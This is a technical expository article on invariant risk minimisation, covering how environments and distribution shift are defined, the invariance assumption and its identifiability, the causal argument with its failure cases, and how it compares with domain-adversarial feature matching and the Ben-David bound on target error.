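# Invariant risk minimisation and the identifiability of feature maps under distribution shift

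## Environments, distribution shift and the two parts of a predictor

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training a predictor on data from several settings so that it also works in settings absent from the training data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) with a thought experiment. Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels in photographs, where most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network does well on similar photographs but misclassifies easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. A pattern like this, which helps in training but misleads later, is called a spurious correlation.

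The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image tagger tagged a picture of a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for either of two pictures of cows by the sea. Three pictures are weak evidence, but the paper's main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A network trained on photographs from ten locations mislabelled 19.06% of test photographs from those locations and 41.04% of those from nine new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so it probably does not explain the gap.

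*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) comes closer to the thought experiment. Its training photographs mostly showed cows on grass and birds on water, with a correlation of 0.9 between animal and background, and its test photographs swapped the backgrounds. ResNet-18, a standard image network, classified 59.9% of the swapped photographs correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Models have since grown much larger, but the problem persists. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, ran BioCLIP 2, a large model pretrained on biological images, at 546 camera sites without further training. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 sites and was between 50% and 80% at 162 others. Sites differ in their animals as well as their scenery, so this variation does not measure the effect of background alone. Sarridis,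 Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 models that match images with text. On a test where the background and a nearby object can both mislead the model, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of images had almost no rank correlation with model size (0.05) and a moderate one with the amount of training data (0.41).

### Environments and risk

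An environment is one setting in which data arise, such as one camera site, one hospital or one country's photographs. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, where the task is the same but the vocabulary differs. An environment e is represented by a joint distribution Pᵉ(X, Y), which gives the probability of each pairing of an input X with a label Y. The source environments supply the labelled training data, and the target is the environment where someone will use the predictor. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes source and target as two joint distributions, each with its own distribution of inputs and its own distribution of labels for a given input. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the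 data the predictor is later used on.

A loss function ℓ scores one prediction against one label. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)]

The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training examples and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pool. The pool is a mixture of the training environments, and using ERM means assuming that the target follows the same mixture. The landscape rule works well if this assumption holds, but otherwise a low average loss on the pool does not guarantee a low loss on the target.

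A more cautious aim is a low worst-case risk, which is the largest Rᵉ(f) over all environments considered possible, including unseen ones. Which environments to include is a choice, and Arjovsky and colleagues choose a very broad set that covers both observed and hypothetical conditions, including environments in which the Sun has been switched off. Nobody can compute this maximum from data, because there is no data from most of these environments. A method therefore needs some way to relate the few training environments to the rest, and IRM does this with an assumption about features.

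### Feature map and classifier

IRM's predictor has two parts. A feature map Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction, so the whole predictor w∘Φ maps an input x to w(Φ(x)). The word "classifier" here also covers regression, where the prediction is a number. For the photographs, Φ might return the shape of the animal, the colour of the background, or both. In a neural network, w is usually the last linear layer and Φ is everything before it. For example, Grunenwald and colleagues pass each text through DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, to get 768 numbers, then train a single linear layer on them. The division between Φ and w is partly arbitrary, because multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the linear layer's weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged.

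Once Φ is fixed, the best w under squared loss has a simple form. Let m(h) = E[Y | Φ(X) = h], the average label among inputs whose features equal h. Then for any classifier w,

E[(Y − w(Φ(X)))²] = E[(Y − m(Φ(X)))²] + E[(m(Φ(X)) − w(Φ(X)))²]

The cross term drops out because Y − m averages to zero among inputs with the same features. The first term on the right does not depend on w, and the second is zero when w equals m. So the best prediction is the conditional expectation of the label given the features, and the remaining error is the variance of the labels around it. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best prediction is the conditional probability of each class.

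All of this holds within one environment. In another environment, the average label for the same features may differ, and then the best classifier differs too. IRM looks for a feature map for which the best classifier is the same across environments.

### Causes, effects and interventions

The main reason to expect such features to exist comes from causal models. A structural equation model has one equation per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables, where X₁ is a cause of the label Y and X₂ is an effect of it:

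- X₁ ← noise of variance σ²
- Y ← X₁ + noise of variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + noise of variance 1

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. The arrows matter because an intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an espresso machine, where the barometer reading predicts the boiler pressure well. If someone breaks the barometer so that it reads zero, the pressure does not change, but the reading no longer predicts it. In the model above, X₂ corresponds to the barometer reading.

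Each intervention on the model yields a new environment. Arjovsky and his co-authors allow any change to the equations for X₁ and X₂. For Y, they require the average given its causes to stay the same and let the noise vary only within a finite range. We use two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20, and predict Y by least squares. The errors below follow from the equations.

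| Inputs used | Weights at σ² = 10 | Weights at σ² = 20 | Mean squared error (σ² = 10; 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10; 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952; 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909; 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same weight in both environments, but it also has by far the largest training error of the three. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives X₁ a weight of 0.0625 and X₂ a weight of 0.9375, for an average error of 0.94, compared with 15 for the regression on X₁ alone. But if an intervention sets X₂ to a million, the ERM predictor's error rises to about 9 × 10¹¹, while the X₁ predictor's error does not change. A much milder change also reverses the ranking. At σ² = 0.1, with the equation for X₂ unchanged, the ERM predictor has an error of 0.88 and the X₁ predictor has an error of 0.1.

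Minimising the largest risk among the training environments, instead of the average, makes little difference in this example. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Here, every stationary point of such an average gives X₂ a weight between 0.909 and 0.952.

X₂ misleads because it is an effect of the label. Grunenwald and colleagues list two other ways a feature can mislead. A hidden common cause can influence both the feature and the label, or whether an example enters the dataset can depend on both, which creates a correlation in the sample even though neither influences the other. The cow example could be either of these. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the green backgrounds to selection bias in which photographs people took, whereas Kaddour and colleagues attribute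 them to the cow's natural habitat.

### What can shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X)·P(Y|X) = P(Y)·P(X|Y), and the standard kinds of shift hold one factor fixed while another changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out three of them:

- Covariate shift: the inputs P(X) change and P(Y|X) stays.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: the label frequencies P(Y) change and P(X|Y) stays.
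- Concept shift: the relation P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the kind of shift to expect depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. If the input causes the label, there is no reason to expect a change in the inputs to alter the mechanism that produces the label, so covariate shift is the natural case. A fitted rule may still need revision, because with finite data it was fitted mostly where training inputs were common. If the label causes the input, label shift is the natural case. In their example of handwritten digits, the intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7.

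Label shift changes P(Y|X). *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infection that prevention makes rarer without changing how it presents. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of infected people and 10% of others. If 20% of people are infected, someone with the symptom has a 67% chance of being infected. If prevention lowers the infected share to 5%, that chance falls to 30%.

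The cows and camels example falls under more than one of these headings. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the example into equations with three environments. The share of animals on their usual background is 95%, 97% and 99%, and the share of cows is 30%, 50% and 70%, so both the label frequencies and the link between label and background change from one environment to the next. The background signal is a hundred times larger than the animal signal.

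IRM adds the point that whether the relation between label and input shifts depends on which part of the input one looks at. In the three-variable model, the average of Y given X₁ and X₂ changes with σ², but the average of Y given X₁ alone stays the same. Only the variance around that second average changes. The choice of feature map therefore also determines which shifts the classifier will face.

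### What pooling and shuffling discard

Differences between environments are evidence of which relations change, and ordinary data preparation removes that evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The original NIST images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling made the two sets more alike, but it also removed the evidence of what stays stable from one writer to the next.

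The cow example illustrates what pooling loses. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on green in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. For simplicity, suppose each country has as many camels as cows, with 20% of the camels on green in the first and 10% in the second. A green background then means "cow" with probability 80% in the first country and 90% in the second. If we pool equal numbers of photographs from both, the probability is 85%. We would get the same pooled distribution of backgrounds and labels if 85% of cows and 15% of camels stood on green in both countries, and in that case the background would be a stable guide across the training data. We need the country labels to tell these two cases apart, however many photographs we pool.

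The environment labels have to be meaningful, though. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them can't show which correlations are stable. Splitting along an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relation. In the essay *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, borrows a remark from the philosophy of social science that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

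Most work on IRM addresses one of two questions. The first is whether there is a feature map that predicts well and keeps the same best classifier in every environment that matters. The causal argument that such a map exists assumes that all environments share one underlying model, and Kaddour and colleagues warn that such assumptions are difficult to verify. The second question is whether the training data can reveal the map if it exists. Lopez-Paz calls this problem doubly underspecified, since the data cover only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. More examples from the same environments help only with the second shortage. If cows stand on green equally often in every training country, for example, the background looks as stable as the shape of the animal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore takes the scientific question to be whether the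 chosen environments make the invariant predictor identifiable, that is, whether unlimited data from them would single it out.

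## The assumption that one feature map serves every environment

IRM rests on the assumption that some feature map has the same best classifier in every environment. In the definition of Arjovsky and colleagues, a feature map Φ elicits an invariant predictor w∘Φ across a set of environments ℰ if a single classifier w satisfies

w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), for every e in ℰ.

A feature map Φ is invariant if a single function w of its features minimises the risk in every environment, compared with all other functions of those features, including nonlinear ones. Arjovsky and colleagues show why allowing nonlinear functions matters with an example in which the label is Y = X² and X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that changes between environments. Squaring X gives the best prediction in every environment, so the map Φ(X) = X is invariant. If w could only multiply X by a number, the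 best number would be zero, and X would look useless even though it is the only cause of Y.

Under squared loss, the best classifier in one environment is the average label given the features. This leads to an equivalent condition: Φ is invariant across ℰ if and only if, for every two environments e and e′ in ℰ,

E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

for every feature value h that occurs in both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, write out the proof. If w is best in both environments, then w(h) equals both averages wherever h occurs in both, so the averages agree. Conversely, if they agree on every overlap, let w(h) be the average label in any environment where h occurs. The choice of environment makes no difference, and this w is best in all of them. The proof also works for two classes under logistic loss, where the best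 output is the log-odds of the label and the average label determines the log-odds. If the features separate the classes perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimiser, and Kamath and colleagues then only require w to come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk.

For cross-entropy, Lopez-Paz states the condition as independence between the label and the environment, given the features. With a yes-or-no label, this is equivalent to the squared-loss condition, because the average label determines the whole distribution. With a numerical label, the squared-loss condition is weaker, because it lets the spread of the labels differ between environments.

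Because the invariance condition applies only to feature values that environments share, a map can satisfy it by giving each environment different values. Suppose every camera prints its site's name in the corner of the photograph, and Φ keeps the name. No feature value then occurs at two sites, so the condition holds trivially, and w can apply a different rule at each site. Φ is invariant across the training sites, but training does not determine what w should predict at a new one.

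### One source and one target

For one source S and one target T, the assumption reads

E_S[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_T[Y | Φ(X) = h] for every h that occurs in both.

Write m_S(h) and m_T(h) for the two sides. If we use the source's best classifier in the target, its squared error there is

R_T(m_S∘Φ) = E_T[(Y − m_T(Φ(X)))²] + E_T[(m_T(Φ(X)) − m_S(Φ(X)))²].

If every feature value in the target also occurs in the source, the assumption makes the last term zero. The classifier fitted on the source is then the best classifier on Φ for the target, and finding it requires no target labels. The assumption implies nothing for feature values that don't occur in the source. For those values, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest giving w a simple form, such as a linear one, in the hope that a simple rule that holds in every training environment also holds beyond them. This is a further assumption that can't be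 tested with the training data.

The strong form of the assumption is that the same feature map and the same classifier work in every environment. The weak form keeps the map but allows refitting the classifier on labelled data from the target environment. It only requires the map Φ to retain enough information for some classifier in each environment to predict about as well as the best predictor on the whole input, so the average labels can differ between environments.

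The two forms of the assumption differ when the background is reversed. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and Φ returns only whether the background is green. In the source, 90% of cows and 10% of camels stand on green, and in the target these shares are reversed. A classifier refitted in each environment errs 10% of the time in both. But a single classifier that labels green pictures as cows and the rest as camels errs 10% of the time in the source and 90% in the target, and no other single classifier using Φ has a lower total. Arjovsky and colleagues note that work on adapting predictors to a new environment often treats this total, the lowest summed error of one shared classifier over source and target, as a constant, although it depends on Φ.

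The map Φ(x) = x always satisfies the weak form, so the weak form is a substantive assumption only if Φ has to be small or w has to be simple enough to fit on the few labels available. With plenty of target labels, the weak form can also be a better basis for prediction than the strong form. In the three-variable model introduced earlier, where X₁ is a cause of the label and X₂ an effect, refitting on both inputs gives an error of σ²/(σ² + 1), while regression on X₁ alone gives σ². The refitted predictor has the lower error at every noise level, although the difference is small at σ² = 0.1, where the errors are 0.091 and 0.1. The strong form is mainly useful when there are few or no target labels.

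### The IRM programme and identifiability

IRM turns the strong form into a constrained optimisation over the training environments ℰ_train:

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over e in ℰ_train,
subject to w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), for every e in ℰ_train.

The constraints enforce invariance, and minimising the sum selects the most accurate predictor that satisfies them. Each constraint contains its own minimisation, which makes the programme hard to solve directly.

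Kamath and colleagues restate the programme in terms of a set. Let I(ℰ) contain every predictor that equals w∘Φ for some Φ and some w that is best on Φ in all the environments of ℰ. IRM then chooses the member of I(ℰ_train) with the lowest total training risk. Adding environments adds constraints, so I(ℰ_all) ⊆ I(ℰ_train), where ℰ_all contains the unseen environments as well. The training environments identify the invariant predictors if the two sets are equal:

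I(ℰ_train) = I(ℰ_all).

Kamath and colleagues call this equality an implicit premise of IRM. With a single training environment, every feature map is invariant, so the constraint excludes nothing useful and IRM reduces to ERM.

The two-bit model is small enough to list every case. The label is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The input X₁ equals the label except for a flip with probability α, which is the same in every environment, and X₂ equals the label except for a flip with probability β, which varies between environments. There are four possible inputs, and a feature map matters only for how it groups them. Of the 15 possible groupings, three are invariant: putting all four inputs together, keeping only X₁, and keeping only the product X₁X₂. The average label in every group is zero under the first and third, so I(ℰ) contains only the zero predictor and (1 − 2α)X₁. Any two environments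 with different β give these same two predictors, so two environments are enough to identify the set. With α = 0.25, the mean squared error is 0.75 for the predictor on X₁ and 1 for the zero predictor, so IRM selects the predictor on X₁.

The example also shows that a predictor in I(ℰ) need not determine a unique feature map, since the constant map and the product map both give the zero predictor. Even when the two sets are equal, the member with the lowest training risk may not predict best in unseen environments.

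### The three-variable model with noise variances 10 and 20

The definition explains why the regressions in the three-variable model behave as they do. Given X₁, the label has mean X₁ and variance σ². X₂ is a second measurement of the label, with noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each source of information by the inverse of its variance:

Ŷ = (X₁/σ² + X₂) / (1/σ² + 1) = X₁/(σ² + 1) + X₂·σ²/(σ² + 1)

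As σ² rises, X₁ predicts the label less accurately and the best w puts less weight on X₁ and more on X₂, so no single w that uses both inputs is best in both environments.

| Features | Best weights at σ² = 10 | Best weights at σ² = 20 | Invariant? | Total training risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant map) | predicts 0 | predicts 0 | yes | 60 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | yes | 30 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | no | 1.93 |
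| X₂ − 2X₁ | 0 | 0 | yes | 60 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | no | 1.86 |

These rows cover every linear feature map that can be invariant here. A single feature aX₁ + bX₂ has the best weight σ²(a + 2b) / (σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b²) + b²), which is independent of σ² only if b = 0 or a = −2b. The only invariant predictors are therefore X₁, with a total risk of 30, and zero, with a total risk of 60, so IRM selects X₁.

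A constant feature map can be invariant but useless. Tang and Liu (2024) point out in *CRIC* that a map sending every input to zero gets a perfect score on their measure of how far a learned feature map is from invariance. This holds only if the average label is the same in every environment. In the equations for cows and camels, the share of cows differs between environments, so the constant map is not invariant.

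X₂ − 2X₁ is a less obvious case. Its correlation with the label is zero at every σ². But when X₂ is held at zero, the feature becomes −2X₁ and predicts the label well, so its invariance was an accident of the training environments. The zero predictor is also excluded from I(ℰ_all), because an intervention that adds 5 to X₁ raises the average label by 5. Strictly speaking, then, these two environments do not identify the set. The failure is harmless in this case because the zero predictor has the higher training risk, so IRM discards it.

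### The causal argument and its origin

The idea that causal relations stay put when other things change is much older than IRM. Economists discussed it as "autonomy" in the 1940s. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned it into a statistical method, invariant causal prediction, which looks for the direct causes of a label among measured variables. They assume that there is a set of inputs S\* and a vector of coefficients γ\*, zero outside S\*, such that in every environment

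Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ\* + εᵉ,

where μ is a constant and the noise εᵉ is independent of the inputs in S\* and has the same distribution everywhere. The inputs may have any distribution. The assumption doesn't mention causes, and Peters and colleagues say that they left the word out deliberately. They then prove that the direct causes of Y satisfy it, given three premises:

- Shared mechanism: one structural equation model underlies all the environments, which differ only through interventions on it.
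- Untouched label: no intervention changes the equation for Y.
- Observed causes: the inputs include all the direct causes, and the noise in Y is independent of them.

Y comes from the same equation in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same noise distribution, because no intervention has changed that equation. The noise is independent of the causes of Y, so the distribution of Y given its causes is also the same in every environment.

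The method tests this property on every subset of the inputs. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for instance, one gene's activity varied clearly more with interventions than without them, so the empty set failed the test. Given a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant. A non-significant difference is weak evidence of invariance, so the method returns only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the set of true causes passes with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, every input returned is a true cause. With a single environment, the empty set also passes, so the method returns no inputs.

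IRM relaxes invariant causal prediction in two ways. First, it requires only that the average label, given the features, be the same in every environment. It therefore accepts X₁, the true cause in the three-variable model, whereas a test for equal residual distributions rejects X₁ because the residuals of the regression on it vary more in one environment than in the other. Second, IRM searches over feature maps instead of subsets of variables, because no individual pixel causes an image's label. For images, it replaces the assumption that the causes are observed with the assumption that the feature map Φ can recover the relevant latent variables from the pixels.

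Arjovsky and colleagues state that, under their premises, three properties of a predictor coincide: it is invariant across all valid interventions, it uses only the direct causes of the label, and it has the lowest possible worst-case risk. This equivalence refers to ℰ_all, which contains interventions on every input. A few training environments contain far fewer interventions, so a feature that is invariant across them need not be a cause of the label. Fokoué (2026) does not address this gap in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, where one step of a proof infers that a feature whose relation to the label never changes is "hence causal".

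The assumption of a shared mechanism is the hardest premise to support with data. Kamath and colleagues note that adding one unrelated environment to ℰ_all is enough to break any invariance found in training, and the training data cannot rule out such an environment. The other premises can fail in more specific ways.

### Hidden causes

Suppose a hidden variable U affects both the input, X = U + V, and the label, Y = X + U, where U has variance 1 and all means are zero. The variance of V is 1 in one environment and 4 in another. A one-unit intervention on X raises Y by one unit. But X is also positively correlated with U, so the regression of Y on X has a slope of 1.5 in the first environment and 1.2 in the second. X is therefore not an invariant feature, even though it is a direct cause of Y and both the equation for Y and the distribution of U are the same in the two environments. A constant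 feature map is invariant, but it carries no information about Y.

The causal predictor f(x) = x has a squared error of 1 in both environments. The regressions have errors of 0.5 and 0.8, so f is not the best predictor in either environment, and IRM's constraint excludes it. Yet f is the only linear predictor whose error stays bounded as the variance of V grows. So under hidden confounding, the causal predictor can fail IRM's definition of invariance even when it has the lowest worst-case risk. Peters and colleagues propose a different test, which requires only that Y − Xγ have the same distribution in every environment. In the example, Y − X equals U, so the true coefficient passes. This test is harder to compute because ordinary regression no longer finds the candidate γ.

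More recent work describes the same failure more generally. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) treats the case where some of the direct causes are missing from the data. A prediction from the observed causes averages over the missing ones, so it becomes inaccurate when the distribution of the missing causes given the observed ones changes. In *When Shift Happens* (2025), a shift in one hidden variable can change the inputs, the label frequencies and the relation between inputs and labels at once. The joint distribution of inputs and label given the hidden variable stays the same, but a learner can't condition on a variable it can't observe. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) also finds that hidden variables break the hypothesis behind the guarantee of invariant causal prediction. Hidden causes are common in practice, so this looks like the most serious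 objection to the causal argument.

### An effect that nobody intervenes on

Suppose instead that the environments in the three-variable model differ only in the variance of X₁, which is 1 in one and 4 in the other. The noise terms in Y and X₂ both still have variance 1. The regression on both inputs then has weights 0.5 and 0.5 in each environment, so the pair (X₁, X₂) is an invariant feature map. Its error is 0.5, half that of X₁ alone, so IRM chooses the pair even though X₂ is an effect of the label. This is a counterexample to Fokoué's inference. The difference between I(ℰ_train) and I(ℰ_all) is harmful here because, if the noise in X₂ has variance 9 in a new environment, the error of the chosen predictor rises to 2.5, while the error of X₁ alone is still 1.

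Invariant causal prediction handles this case better. Two subsets pass its tests, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, and their intersection, {X₁}, is the true cause. But the intersection can also be empty when Y does have causes. Peters and colleagues construct three environments in which Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise, and X₃ is the negative of X₂ plus independent noise. One environment is undisturbed, one holds X₂ at zero and one holds X₃ at zero. The effects cancel so that Y has the same distribution in all three. The empty set therefore passes the tests, and the method returns no causes. IRM would keep both inputs here, because they are invariant as a pair and predict better than a constant.

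Whether IRM is wrong to use an effect depends on what will change later. If no future environment disturbs X₂, the pair is the better choice. James Woodward, a philosopher whom Lopez-Paz quotes, argues that a claim that a relation is invariant is incomplete unless it specifies the changes under which the relation is invariant.

### Shifting label frequencies

Label frequencies can shift in two ways, only one of which is compatible with the causal argument. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.9 when a binary cause is present and 0.1 when it is absent. If the cause goes from being present in 50% of cases to 20%, the share of positive labels falls from 50% to 26%. The probability of the label given the cause does not change, so the feature map that returns the cause is still invariant. But the distribution of that feature has changed, so a method that matches feature distributions across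 environments would penalise the map.

If the label is itself the cause of the input, a change in its frequency is an intervention on the label, and the premise of the untouched label fails. By Bayes' rule,

odds of Y = 1 given Φ(X) = h equal (odds of Y = 1) × P(h | Y = 1) / P(h | Y = 0).

Under pure label shift, the prior odds of the label change but the likelihood ratio at each feature value h does not. The posterior odds therefore change at every h, except where the likelihood ratio is zero or infinite, so a feature map is invariant only if the features determine the label with certainty. This is why the symptom in the infection example predicted infection less reliably once infections became rarer.

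The strength of this objection to IRM in image classification depends on whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. Schölkopf and colleagues treat the label as the cause in their handwritten digit example. In the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization*, one character argues that the pixels cause the label in most datasets, because people chose the label by looking at the image, and that using several annotators makes the label nearly deterministic given the image. On that view, a change in the share of cows does little damage to a feature map that captures the animal's shape. According to the same dialogue, this view doesn't extend to an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy.

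### Invariance without causes

Arjovsky and colleagues take invariance as the main feature of causation and don't regard causal graphs as the foundation. They treat laws like the ideal gas law as proper targets for IRM, because that law holds across experiments even though it is hard to say which of pressure, volume and temperature causes the others.

Lopez-Paz goes further in *Against All Likelihood*, arguing that invariance is a better sign of truth than probability. If a language model's training text repeats often enough that the capital of France is Berlin, the model will assign that sentence a high probability, which is correct by its training objective. People reject the claim because newspapers, teachers and encyclopaedias contradict it. The essay builds on the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that an objective fact is invariant under all admissible transformations, and equates these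 transformations with IRM's environments. It proposes that a language model answer a question from several perspectives, such as those of three medical specialists, and keep what the answers have in common. The essay only sketches this procedure and reports no experiment with it.

Lopez-Paz also concedes that evidence that IRM outperforms ERM is limited, and attributes this partly to labels that carry only a few bits of information per example and partly to the difficulty of the optimisation. The main counterargument the essay considers is the scaling hypothesis, which holds that a large enough dataset would contain every correlation under every environment, making a separate principle of invariance unnecessary. Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments. That is a good reason to expect distribution shift to persist, but it doesn't show that training for invariance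 handles the shift better than training on more data.

Lopez-Paz also concedes that the perspectives one model generates all come from the same training text, so they can't expose an error that runs throughout that text. This matters for identifiability because an answer can be stable across every perspective and still be false, much as X₂ had a stable weight in every training environment until something disturbed it. As a remedy, Lopez-Paz proposes getting environments from other models, retrieved documents, or experiments.

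## Matching feature distributions between a source and a target

An older way to find a shared feature map is to make the distribution of features similar in the source and the target. Unlike IRM, which uses no target data, this approach needs unlabelled data from the target as well as labelled data from the source. This setting is called unsupervised domain adaptation. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that is trained on current users' email and must then filter the email of a new user, whose messages nobody has labelled yet.

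The best-known method of this kind comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). Besides the feature map Φ and the classifier w, the network has a domain classifier, which guesses from the features whether an example came from the source or the target. During training, a "gradient reversal layer" multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by a negative number before it reaches Φ. A step that would make the two environments easier to tell apart therefore moves Φ in the opposite direction. In general form, such methods

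minimise R_S(w∘Φ) + α·D(P_S(Φ(X)), P_T(Φ(X))) over Φ and w,

where D is a distance between distributions and α sets how much the match counts.

### Three requirements on the features

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) sort methods by what each method tries to keep the same across environments. Domain-adversarial training tries to keep P(Φ(X)) the same. Other methods try to keep P(Φ(X)|Y) the same, so that the features of cows have one distribution in every environment and those of camels have another. IRM requires E[Y|Φ(X)] to be the same. None of these conditions implies another, as three examples from earlier sections show. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the source and the second is for the target.

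| Feature and shift | Frequency of the feature | Frequency among positives | Share of positives given the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green background, link to cows reversed | 50%; 50% | 90%; 10% | 90%; 10% |
| Symptom, infected share falls from 20% to 5% | 24%; 13.5% | 80%; 80% | 67%; 30% |
| Cause of the label, becomes rarer | 50%; 20% | 90%; 69% | 90%; 90% |

In the first row, a domain classifier could only guess, although the link between background and label has reversed.

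When label frequencies differ between two environments, no feature map can both match P(Φ(X)) across them and be invariant in IRM's sense. The overall share of positives is the average of E[Y|Φ(X)] over the distribution of Φ(X), so if that expectation and that distribution are the same in both environments, the share of positives must be too.

Matching P(Φ(X)|Y), in the third row, has a similar problem. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a discrete input whose distribution changes while its noisy relation to the label stays fixed. They find that for almost every pair of input distributions, no informative feature map gives the same P(Φ(X)|Y) under both, even though the raw input already satisfies IRM's requirement.

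The right requirement depends on the causal structure of the data. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, assume that a hidden factor, such as the lighting in a room, affects the input but does not cause the label. A hidden common cause links this factor to the label, and only the distribution of the common cause changes between environments. The features worth keeping are those that a change in the hidden factor would leave alone. Wang and Veitch prove that such features satisfy a different requirement in each of three cases:

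- Same P(Φ(X)|Y), if the label causes the input. An example is eye disease in retinal photographs from different clinics.
- Same P(Φ(X)), if the input affects the label and the common cause affects the label too. An example is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful, where upbeat people may write differently and also judge reviews more kindly.
- Same P(Y|Φ(X)), if the input contains both causes and effects of the label. An example is predicting a disease from a large set of medical tests, where the features worth keeping are the causes of the disease.

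Matching feature distributions does not guarantee that the feature is the right one. The green background, for example, has the same P(Φ(X)) in both environments but is still the wrong feature. Wang and Veitch also warn that enforcing the wrong requirement may make a model depend more on the hidden factor.

Wang and Veitch's result gives little support to domain-adversarial matching. Matching is the right requirement only in the review case, where the common cause can arbitrarily change the relation between good features and the label. Without further assumptions, there may be no single classifier that works in every environment. The remaining problem is smaller in the retinal case, because only the label frequencies interfere. Wang and Veitch correct for them by weighting each example by P₀(Y)/Pᵉ(Y), where P₀ is a fixed reference distribution of labels, before applying IRM's condition.

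### The bound on target error

The usual justification for matching is a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Fix a feature map and a class of yes-or-no classifiers on its features, and write ε_S(w) and ε_T(w) for the error rates of w in the source and the target. With unlimited data, every w in the class satisfies

ε_T(w) ≤ ε_S(w) + ½d + λ.

The first term is the source error, which labelled source data can estimate. The second involves a divergence between the two feature distributions:

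d = 2 · max over w, w′ of |P_S(w ≠ w′) − P_T(w ≠ w′)|.

The divergence compares how often two classifiers disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. It can be estimated from unlabelled data. In practice, one trains a classifier to separate source examples from target examples, and a low error means a large divergence. With finite samples, the bound has an additional term that shrinks as the samples grow.

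The last term is the joint error of the best shared classifier:

λ = min over w̄ of [ε_S(w̄) + ε_T(w̄)].

The proof compares w with this best classifier w\*. In the target, w can err only where w\* errs or where the two disagree, so ε_T(w) ≤ ε_T(w\*) + P_T(w ≠ w\*). The probability of disagreement is at most ½d higher in the target than in the source. In the source, the two disagree only where at least one of them errs, so that probability is at most ε_S(w) + ε_S(w\*). The two errors of w\*, ε_S(w\*) and ε_T(w\*), sum to λ.

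Estimating λ requires target labels. Suppose the features have the same distribution in both environments and some classifier labels the source perfectly. If the target follows the same labelling rule, λ is 0. If every target label is reversed, each classifier is wrong in the target exactly where it is right in the source, so λ is 1. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are identical in the two cases, so λ cannot be determined from them.

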